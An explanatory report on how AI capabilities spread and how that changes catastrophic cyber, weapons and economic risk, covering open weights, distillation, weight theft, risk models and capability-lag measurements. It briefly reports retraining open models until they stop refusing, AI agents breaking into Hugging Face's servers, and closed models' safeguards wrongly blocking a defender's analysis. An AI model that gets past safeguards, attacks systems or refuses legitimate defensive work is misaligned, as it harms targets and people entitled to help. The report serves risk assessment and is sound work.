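# Assessing how the spread of AI capabilities changes the risk of weapons, cyber and economic catastrophes

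## What it means for an AI capability to spread, and which catastrophes are at issue

Capability diffusion is the spread of abilities once limited to the most advanced AI systems to more people at lower cost. A company might train a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. For some months, only that company and its customers have this ability. Then rivals match it, someone publishes a model of similar skill, running costs fall, and eventually people without much money can use it too. Governments and researchers study this process because some of these abilities affect dangers much older than AI: weapons that kill on a mass scale, attacks on computer networks, and economic or financial collapse.

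*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a capability as a task that a system can perform and how well it performs it under specific conditions. The conditions matter because the same model can do more with a web browser and a code editor than without them. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models count as frontier models therefore changes over time, while a particular capability stays the same and becomes easier to get after it first appears.

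Every such model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training code and data.

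Having access to a capability is different from being able to use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in a causal chain in which a developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails tailored to a company's staff. The emails may fool nobody, or the files they help the criminal reach may be worthless. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, and a user has to know enough to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers. Physical tasks require materials and practice as well. Commercial products close some of these gaps. Underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to *2026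 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), an AAP press release on the expert assessment.

Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's success at a task compared with the other tools that person has. To measure it, researchers set two groups the same task, giving one group the model and the other only existing tools such as the internet. If 20 people in 100 succeed without the model and 30 in 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model with excellent exam results may give no uplift to an expert who already knows the answers, or to a beginner whose difficulty is handling equipment.

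The result depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. It may show a large uplift over a search engine but only a small one over last year's free models. Marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to that from existing models and tools, also depends on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. For example, twelve releases that each raise a risk by 3 percent would together raise it by about 43 percent.

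### How capabilities spread

The most direct way for an AI capability to spread is open release. Even if hosting sites delete a published model, people keep the copies they have already made, and anyone with a copy can retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer also cannot monitor what users do with those copies. A recent example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Moonshot ranks it below the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but above some advanced closed models at tasks such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

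Capabilities also spread, more slowly, as computation gets cheaper, even if nobody decides to publish them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better chips and training methods. In simplified form, suppose that a capability requires an amount C of effective computation, and that a developer's effective computation is its budget B multiplied by the current efficiency E. The developer can train a model with that capability once B × E reaches C. A company with a hundred times a university's budget gets there first, and the university follows when efficiency has grown a hundredfold. This is the access effect. By then, the company can train a far stronger model for the same money, which is the performance effect. Smaller developers can therefore reach a given capability while remaining behind the leader,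 which will usually be the first to reach a dangerous one. Bernardi and colleagues give the early example of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

A developer can also send a stronger model a very large number of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. This technique, called distillation, has ordinary, legitimate uses. But in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of using it in violation of American developers' terms of use. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of requests, partly through resellers that hid who was asking, and so reduced the time and cost of building their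 own models.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out after that period. More important for diffusion, they allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic. If so, Moonshot combined two routes of diffusion by distilling abilities from a closed model and then releasing them openly to everyone.

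Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights would have the whole model, without its safeguards and without paying to train it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, though Meta's Llama model leaked online in 2023, a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Companies at that level can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. A state that stole a model would have good reason not to share it, so theft may give the model to only one more actor, though a powerful one.

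In the last route, misuse of paid services, a customer opens an account and uses the model for harm without obtaining its weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include cyber operations, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons. Only one case involved the company's most capable class of models. The five biological cases concerned researchers doing advanced work with possible weapons applications, according to Fox Business in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, so these users already had a good deal of training. Unlike the other routes, this one lets the supplier watch for misuse and cut users off. The number of bans is a poor measure of danger, because the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the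 first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026) cover policy violations of every kind.

### Three dangers and their precedents

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm far beyond that of ordinary disasters, but the exact threshold is a matter of choice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls an event catastrophic if it affects roughly 10 percent of the world's population, about 800 million people today, and humanity can still recover. Laws set much lower thresholds.

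Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons face different obstacles to their spread. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material that few states can produce. A chemical weapon requires large quantities of toxic agents and mostly harms people near the point of release. A contagious pathogen multiplies on its own, which is why it dominates discussion of AI and weapons. Grey and Segerie put the toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 50 to 100 million deaths, roughly 3 to 6 percent of everyone then alive. The pandemic shows what a transmissible disease can do to a population without immunity or a vaccine, but because it was natural, it is not evidence of how likely a deliberate release is.

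Large cyber attacks disable or corrupt the computer systems on which hospitals, ports, banks and power grids depend. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious code, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions and made their data unusable. It soon spread beyond Ukraine and halted work at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, among many others. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. That is far below Grey and Segerie's threshold, but NotPetya is a useful precedent because a single operation against one country shut down companies around the world that the attackers may never have thought about.

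An economic or financial catastrophe can happen without an attacker. Before 2008, banks and funds had borrowed heavily to hold securities backed by American home loans. When borrowers began to default, the losses were small compared with the world's total wealth, but lenders could not tell which institutions had suffered them. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lenders stopped lending even to sound firms. World output shrank in 2009 for the first time since the Second World War, and unemployment in the United States reached 10 percent that October. Much of the damage occurred because institutions were linked and had made similar bets.

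### From a capability to a risk

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the event or activity that could cause harm, exposure is the people, property and systems within its reach, and vulnerability is the weakness that lets the hazard harm them. In the 2017 attack, the hazard was the malicious code, and the exposed systems were the machines on networks it could enter. Machines were vulnerable if they lacked a fix that Microsoft had issued that March, or if they were on networks where one stolen password gave access to many machines. The same code would have caused far smaller losses on better-maintained networks.

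Security analysts use a similar scheme for deliberate attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and threat as intent × capability. Threat replaces hazard, and consequence covers much of exposure. Polio illustrates how the factors work. The virus still exists, but vaccination reduced the population's vulnerability and the virus's circulation so sharply that the risk collapsed.

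Because the formula multiplies its factors, an AI capability can contribute to risk but is not a risk by itself. If any other factor is zero, so is the risk. A model that finds software flaws raises the threat to a hospital when a criminal uses it, but lowers the hospital's vulnerability when its own staff use it first. The federation treats the formula as a heuristic rather than a literal equation because the factors influence one another. For example, fixing half of one bank's weaknesses does not halve the risk to the banking system if attackers move to another bank.

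To see where diffusion affects the risk, we can estimate the expected harm from attacks in a year as roughly N × a × p × H, where N is the number of actors both able and willing to attack, a is the number of attempts each one makes, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a successful attempt.

Diffusion can raise N by making more actors capable, and it can raise p through uplift. Most new users of a model mean no harm, but even rare harmful intent matters when there are many users. If one user in a million would attempt an attack, a model with 1,000 users would almost certainly have no such user, but a model with 100 million would have about 100.

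It can also let each actor make more attempts, because software takes over work that used to limit how many they could make. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Each success may then do more harm. A shorter companion paper, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), predicts that AI will add scale and speed to attacks, and points out that even a limited incident can cascade through connected systems. Speed matters because much of the harm from an attack depends on how long defenders take to notice and contain it. These changes multiply, so if N, a and H each double, expected harm rises eightfold.

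Such a sum does not show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one firm fails each year, and the chance that all fail together is practically zero. If all 100 depend on the same model and fail only when it does, the average is still one failure a year, but all 100 fail together about once a century and none fail in other years. Other firms can take over the work of a single firm that fails, but none are left to do so when all 100 fail. Diffusion can create this pattern because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and the original developer cannot make them install a fix.

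Defenders also gain from diffusion. CBS News describes an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards misclassified its requests as an attack and blocked them, so it used open-weight models instead. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Some signatories profit from wide use of open models (NVIDIA sells the chips that run them), but the Hugging Face case supports their argument. How much defenders gain depends on whether they adopt the tools as quickly as attackers do, and a hospital with two IT staff, for example, may not.

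Wider availability can also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Bernardi and colleagues list lower market concentration and a wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of openness. If a country's banks are split evenly between two AI companies, an outage or a bad update at one company affects half the sector. Open-weight models give banks an alternative they can run themselves. This protects them less if they all choose the same model, because they would then share its flaws.

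## Modelling a single path from an AI capability to mass harm

An assessor first narrows a worry about AI to one risk path, a chain of steps leading from an AI capability, through an actor and a target, to harm. A worry such as "AI will help someone attack a hospital" is too vague to quantify, because it doesn't specify who attacks, how they get in or how much damage counts. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks each path into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to specify the attacker, the weakness, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact.

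Chin calls this work risk modelling. The usual term in computer security is threat modelling, but a threat implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. For example, a tightly optimised supply chain can collapse because small failures make one another worse.

A usable version of the hospital scenario might be that criminals encrypt a regional hospital network's records and its computers stay down for more than a week. An assessor can then estimate how often this would happen, and how much more often it would happen if more criminals had a capable model.

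### Frequency and loss

The basic calculation splits the earlier formula for expected harm into two lines:

```
expected events per year = capable actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success
expected loss per year   = expected events per year × loss per success
```

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 groups can carry out an attack, each tries once every 20 years on average, and 1 percent of attempts succeed. That gives 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. Now suppose the capability spreads, and the 20 groups are replaced by 200 less skilled ones that try just as often but succeed only 0.5 percent of the time. That gives 200 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Successful attacks are five times as frequent, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed. If the original 20 groups also remain active, the total is 0.06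 a year.

The change in expected loss depends on the last term, the damage per success. If each success causes $10 billion in damage, the expected loss also rises fivefold, from $100 million to $500 million a year. If the less skilled groups do only a fifth as much damage each time, it stays at $100 million.

Diffusion can raise all four terms, but it acts most directly on the number of capable actors. An average success rate can be misleading because it may fall even as every group improves, if many beginners join. It is safer to do the calculation separately for skilled and unskilled groups and add the results.

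An expected number of events is also different from a probability. If events arrive independently at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Over ten years, that chance is about 10 percent at a rate of 0.01 events a year and about 39 percent at 0.05.

Insurers use a fuller version of the same idea, which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. The total loss by time t is X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the random number of events so far and each Z is the random loss from one of them. The average total is r × t × the average loss, as in the simple equation, but this version also gives the chance of an extreme year. A hundred events costing $1 million each and one event costing $100 million have the same total, but an insurer or a government may be able to absorb only the hundred smaller losses.

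Both versions require someone to have thought of the event. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They say nobody can assign a probability to the third kind. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. In terrorism insurance, a US government programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

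### Fault trees and event trees

The chance of success in the equation covers many steps. A fault tree separates them by starting from the unwanted outcome and working backwards to its causes. The causes are joined by AND gates, where all of them must occur, or OR gates, where one is enough.

```
Hospital network down for more than a week
└─ AND
   ├─ attackers get in
   │  └─ OR: stolen password / unpatched software flaw
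   └─ backups fail
```

The analyst assigns a probability to each cause at the bottom and calculates the probability of the outcome at the top. Using invented numbers, suppose that in a given year attackers have a 10 percent chance of getting in with a stolen password and a 20 percent chance of getting in through a flaw, and that backups fail 25 percent of the time. If these events are independent, the chance that attackers get in is 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 28 percent, and the chance of the outcome is 28 percent × 25 percent = 7 percent. If AI doubles the chance of a break-in through a flaw, the chance of the outcome rises to 11.5 percent.

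The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes sufficient for disaster. This tree has two, and both include failed backups, so better backups reduce the risk however the attackers get in. This makes the tree worth drawing even without reliable numbers.

An event tree runs forwards from something that has already gone wrong:

```
Attackers get in
├─ staff detect them within an hour (60%) → a few machines to clean
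└─ staff miss them (40%)
   ├─ backups work (75%) → days of disruption      [30% of break-ins]
   └─ backups fail (25%) → weeks of closure        [10% of break-ins]
```

An event tree combines the frequency of the first event with the odds at each branch to give the frequency of every outcome. Twenty break-ins a year would lead to an average of twelve minor incidents, six serious ones and two long closures. An event tree is better than a fault tree for studying how defences contain an attack. Analysts often join the two, using a fault tree for how the break-in happens and an event tree for what follows.

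Both methods were first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. SaferAI, a research organisation that wants AI developers to follow this example, recounts the history in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. Critics attacked the study's estimates, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had traced most of the risk to seemingly minor faults, and such faults led to the Three Mile Island accident that year.

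A reactor, however, has a known list of pumps and valves. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the classical methods require analysts to identify most failures in advance. A general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its mistakes can look like correct answers. An attacker using one may also find a way in that no analyst included in the tree, which would make the calculated probability too low.

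### Pricing cyber losses with FAIR

FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is a method for putting a price on cyber risk. It has the same skeleton as the frequency and loss equation:

```
threat events per year × vulnerability → loss events per year
loss events per year × loss magnitude → loss per year
```

Vulnerability here means the chance that a threat event leads to a loss. The analyst enters a range for each quantity. A computer then picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a distribution of yearly losses. A company can use it to see, for instance, that it has a 5 percent chance of losing more than $50 million in a year. This method suits a company deciding how much insurance to buy or whether a new defence is worth its cost.

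Jackson and colleagues see two main problems with using FAIR for AI. Its designers had in mind human attackers with fairly stable habits, and it has no place to record which step of an attack an AI capability makes easier. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes difficulties in pricing cyber losses that apply with or without AI: losses at different companies can occur together, the pattern of losses changes with technology, and a few very large events can account for much of the total. Records from a time when only experts could mount an attack are therefore a poor guide once the capability has spread. A company using FAIR also prices only its own losses, so an assessor of mass harm has to add everyone else's.

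### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The methods described so far require an assessor to choose a scenario first, and that choice may be wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted reactor-style assessment to reduce this problem. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the assessor works through a catalogue of an AI system's features in four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what it can reach and act on) and the areas of life it could affect. For each feature, the assessor considers the harm if the system performs well and the harm if it performs badly, then traces paths from features to harms and from harms back to features.

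```
feature of the system ⇄ steps in the world ⇄ harm → risk band → report card
```

The inputs are mostly informed judgements about the system and its surroundings. The outputs are bands of risk, each with written assumptions and uncertainties, which the assessor collects in a report card. The method suits a new system when nobody knows which danger matters most, because it covers many possible dangers and requires no accident statistics.

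Its weakness is imprecision. Two models in the same band may differ several-fold in expected harm, so wide access could raise the risk considerably without moving it into the next band. Assessors also cannot multiply bands as if they were frequencies. Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but their co-authors include Wisakanto and several people from SaferAI.

### SaferAI's scenario method and its cyber estimates

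SaferAI instead studies a few scenarios in detail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They defined each by an actor, a target and a means of attack. They favoured attacks that had been common and that AI seemed likely to help, and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They estimated every factor in their models twice, once without useful AI and once with AI of a given skill. They measured skill by the hardest task the AI could solve on a benchmark (a standard test).

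```
AI's benchmark score → actors, attempts, success at each step, loss → simulation → yearly loss in dollars
```

Murray and colleagues' fullest example concerns ransomware groups of about ten people that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They assumed that there were 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers, and that 200 of these were groups of the right size and skill. They narrowed the 200 to the 40 percent that attack companies of this size, then to the 40 percent of those that both steal and encrypt data, and then to the 29 percent of those that get in through software flaws, which left about ten groups. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. Each step of an attempt succeeds at least half the time, but only 6.4 percent of attempts succeed at every step. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery.

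```
10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year
```

This estimate of the loss without AI is already very uncertain. The 90 percent range is 1 to 40 for the number of groups and 75 to 500 for attempts. One reason is that published statistics disagree. Figures for how often ransomware attackers steal data run from 30 to 96 percent, partly because the sources measure different things. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that each group member would earn about $210,000 a year before costs, which they found plausible. Scaled up to all affiliates, this implied $600 million in ransoms, reasonably close to an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024.

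To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A typical question was how likely a particular group would be to complete a particular step against a particular target if it had a model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For each factor and skill level, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. With ten factors and five skill levels, each expert could have to give 50 sets of answers. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. SaferAI reports that this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

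In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. The estimates fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average because it had depended on a few very high values. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less dangerous.

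No single factor drove the increase in every scenario, and attempts per actor were never the largest contributor. The human experts disagreed about whether better AI would bring many newcomers into ransomware. Some thought the hardest barrier was being accepted as an affiliate, which a free model does not remove. The LockBit group, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage without an affiliation, for example by using old, openly available ransomware code. If acceptance is the main barrier, the number of capable actors may grow much more slowly than the number of people with access to the AI.

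The human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware attacks against smaller companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

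Even the more cautious simulated experts gave a very wide range. With late-2025 AI, their 90 percent range for this one scenario was about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a 200-fold spread. With AI able to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, it was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The most likely value with late-2025 AI, $103 million, is not directly comparable to the $102 million without AI, because the first is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. Their closeness therefore does not mean that AI adds nothing. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider them more useful for comparing risks, for example to choose which to tackle first.

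The method's main attraction is that a critic can see every assumption and replace it. It has two important gaps for a study of diffusion. The first is that it only multiplies existing activity. If no amateur attacks a certain kind of plant today, the starting number of actors is zero and no multiplier will raise it, even though wide access might make that attack possible for the first time.

The other is that Murray and colleagues give every attacker unrestricted access to the AI while defences stay as they are. Their results therefore describe the end of diffusion and say little about the months before. A simple correction is to weight the two estimates by the share f of attackers who have the capability:

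```
expected loss = (1 − f) × loss without AI + f × loss with AI
```

If a fifth of groups have AI that triples the damage they do, total damage rises by 40 percent (0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4). This calculation covers only existing attackers, so new attackers need a separate estimate.

### Bayesian networks

Multiplying averages also goes wrong when the same cause affects several steps. A Bayesian network deals with this by drawing an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it and attaching a table of probabilities to each one. Murray and colleagues used a simple form of it for their scenarios. For the hospital it might look like this:

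```
                   ┌→ attackers get in ────────┐
strength of model ─┤                           ├→ network down for more than a week
                   └→ attackers disable backups ┘
```

In another invented example, half of all attackers have a strong model. Attackers with the model succeed at each of the two steps 80 percent of the time, and those without it 20 percent. The average for each step is 50 percent, so an analyst who treated the steps as independent would put the chance of completing both at 25 percent. But attackers who do well at one step tend to do well at the other, so the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 34 percent. If the strong model spreads to 90 percent of attackers, the assessor changes only that share, and the chance of completing both steps rises to 58 percent, which raises the estimate of harm.

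An assessor can also use the network to reason from an effect back to its causes. If the attackers have already got in, the chance that they have a strong model rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the chance that they will disable the backups rises from 50 to 68 percent. The assessor can revise a forecast this way after each new test result or incident.

An earlier paper by Jackson and others proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits. The network would include both the attacker's steps and defensive measures, and would give the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold, such as one at which a developer must pause deployment. Bayesian networks are the natural choice when causes overlap or evidence keeps arriving.

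A Bayesian network can require someone to supply a very large number of probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 of them, many for combinations that nobody has observed. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, although attackers and defenders constantly respond to each other. Analysts can work around this by copying the network for each month or year, but that multiplies the number of inputs again.

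### What remains unsettled

Jackson and colleagues drew up their list of open problems after a workshop with 22 experts on AI, cybersecurity and risk modelling. The field has not agreed on which model structure suits each risk, and two teams that model the same scenario differently may struggle to compare their results. Adding factors to a model quickly increases the number of possible pairwise links, from 10 for five factors to 45 for ten. Most analysts therefore assume that the factors are independent, even though AI capabilities tend to improve together. Many workshop participants doubted that the available data could support more complicated models, which may only look more accurate.

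Any set of scenarios also leaves some out, so the total risk estimated from them is best read as a lower bound. That is enough to show that a risk is already too high, and it may be enough to compare two defences, but it is not enough to show that a model is safe to release.

The participants leaned towards using several models. If models with different structures all rank one defence above another, a decision-maker can act on the ranking even when the dollar figures differ. This is sensible unless the models all depend on the same few experts and statistics, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence for the ranking.

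In the discussion published with *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic also questioned whether to split the question up at all, arguing that it would be more accurate to show cybersecurity experts a model and ask for the total yearly damage. The critic reasoned that experts can account for attacks multiplying when they are profitable, defenders spending more as losses mount, and the easiest targets running out, while multiplying fixed factors leaves these effects out. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each may have a different scenario in mind. The critic was unconvinced, saying that if experts agree on the parts but would disagree on the total, the organisers' choice of model is hiding the disagreement. SaferAI has not yet compared the two approaches.

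*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked experts broad questions about AI that could help create self-spreading malicious programs. When they assumed this capability was widely available, their median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage (roughly the scale of NotPetya) in 2026 about tripled. Median expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, but unlike SaferAI's figures, these directly measure the effect of wide availability.

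Direct estimates do not show which step of an attack to defend, so an assessor still needs the detailed model. A direct estimate is most useful as a check on that model. If the model gives $100 million a year and the same experts, asked directly, say $1 billion, the assessor should look for a missing path or a wrong assumption before trusting either figure.

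## Measuring how fast a capability spreads

The share of attackers who have a capability changes from month to month, so an assessor has to estimate how soon each new ability will move beyond the few companies that have it. The usual measure is capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in a more widely available one. For open-weight models, researchers take an open model, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same tests, and subtract the release dates:

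```
capability lag = release date of the open model − release date of the earliest closed model that matches it
```

For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If the first closed model to do as well on cyber tests was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, the lag is a little over four months.

This calculation measures only past lags. An assessor usually wants to know when open models will match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. Averaging the lags for recent closed models would underestimate the typical lag, because the average would include only the models that open ones have already matched, which are the quick cases. For this reason, *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, assigns each lag to the date when the open model caught up.

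### Months behind and points behind

The score gap is a separate measure of how much better the best closed model is than the best open one on the same day. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it when it came out on 20 April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi that day, and three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 7.8 points ahead. That release widened the score gap by 1.7 points but didn't change how long Kimi had taken to match Gemini 3 Pro.

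If the frontier advances at a steady pace, the gap is the lag multiplied by that pace. At two points a month, an open model four months behind is eight points behind. If the pace doubles, the same lag becomes a 16-point gap. The lag better predicts when a known dangerous ability will spread. The gap shows how much stronger a defender's tools can be with access to the best closed models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scores models on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91 percent of them with 400 more points.

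### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of three months on its general index, and in May 2026 it put the lag at four months. The lag is longer on its separate cyber index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

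Two government bodies run their own tests of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag in cyber skills was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models from most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, but overall only to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. An earlier open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind on CAISI's general measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

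| Source | Open models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | average, January 2023 to October 2025 | general | 3 |
| Epoch AI | average, January to May 2026 | general | 4 |
| AISI | releases from January to September 2025 | cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | short cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attack | just under 7 |
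| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general | 6 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6–7 |
| *how far behind are open models* | leading models of 2026 | public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *how far behind are open models* | leading models of 2026 | private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The measured lag depends partly on the rule for deciding that one model matches another. All benchmark scores contain some luck, so Epoch AI recalculates its index many times on random resamples of the results. It treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the May 2026 lag would be six months instead of four.

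Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day of the period and takes the average, which makes its estimate longer. An open model that is four months behind at release will be seven months behind three months later if no better open model has replaced it. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so their figures measure the lag when it is shortest.

Two analyses that start from the same closed model show how much these choices matter. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. *how far behind are open models* measures the time until an open model had reached each of several scores that o1-preview had reached. DeepSeek's R1 was the first to do so, 4.3 months later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) required an open model to match o1-preview's average across several benchmarks. No open model did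 this until an updated version of R1, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

The sources also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that open models catch up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. But this pattern rests on three points, and the latest catch-up times, 4.8 and 6 months, are 56 and 71 percent of the previous 8.5 months. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag has grown since January 2025 on both public and private benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over five months, so the rise is weak evidence that the lag is growing. An assessor can defend a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills in 2026 and should also test how the assessment changes if the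 lag is ten months. Forecasts that rely on the lag continuing to shrink have much weaker support.

### The UK institute's two tests

AISI compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The tasks fall into four levels of difficulty: 18 suit a technically minded person with little security knowledge, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of four months earlier at all four levels, so the match was not limited to easy tasks.

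The second test, called The Last Ones, is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model makes ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and got about as far overall as the older Opus 4.5.

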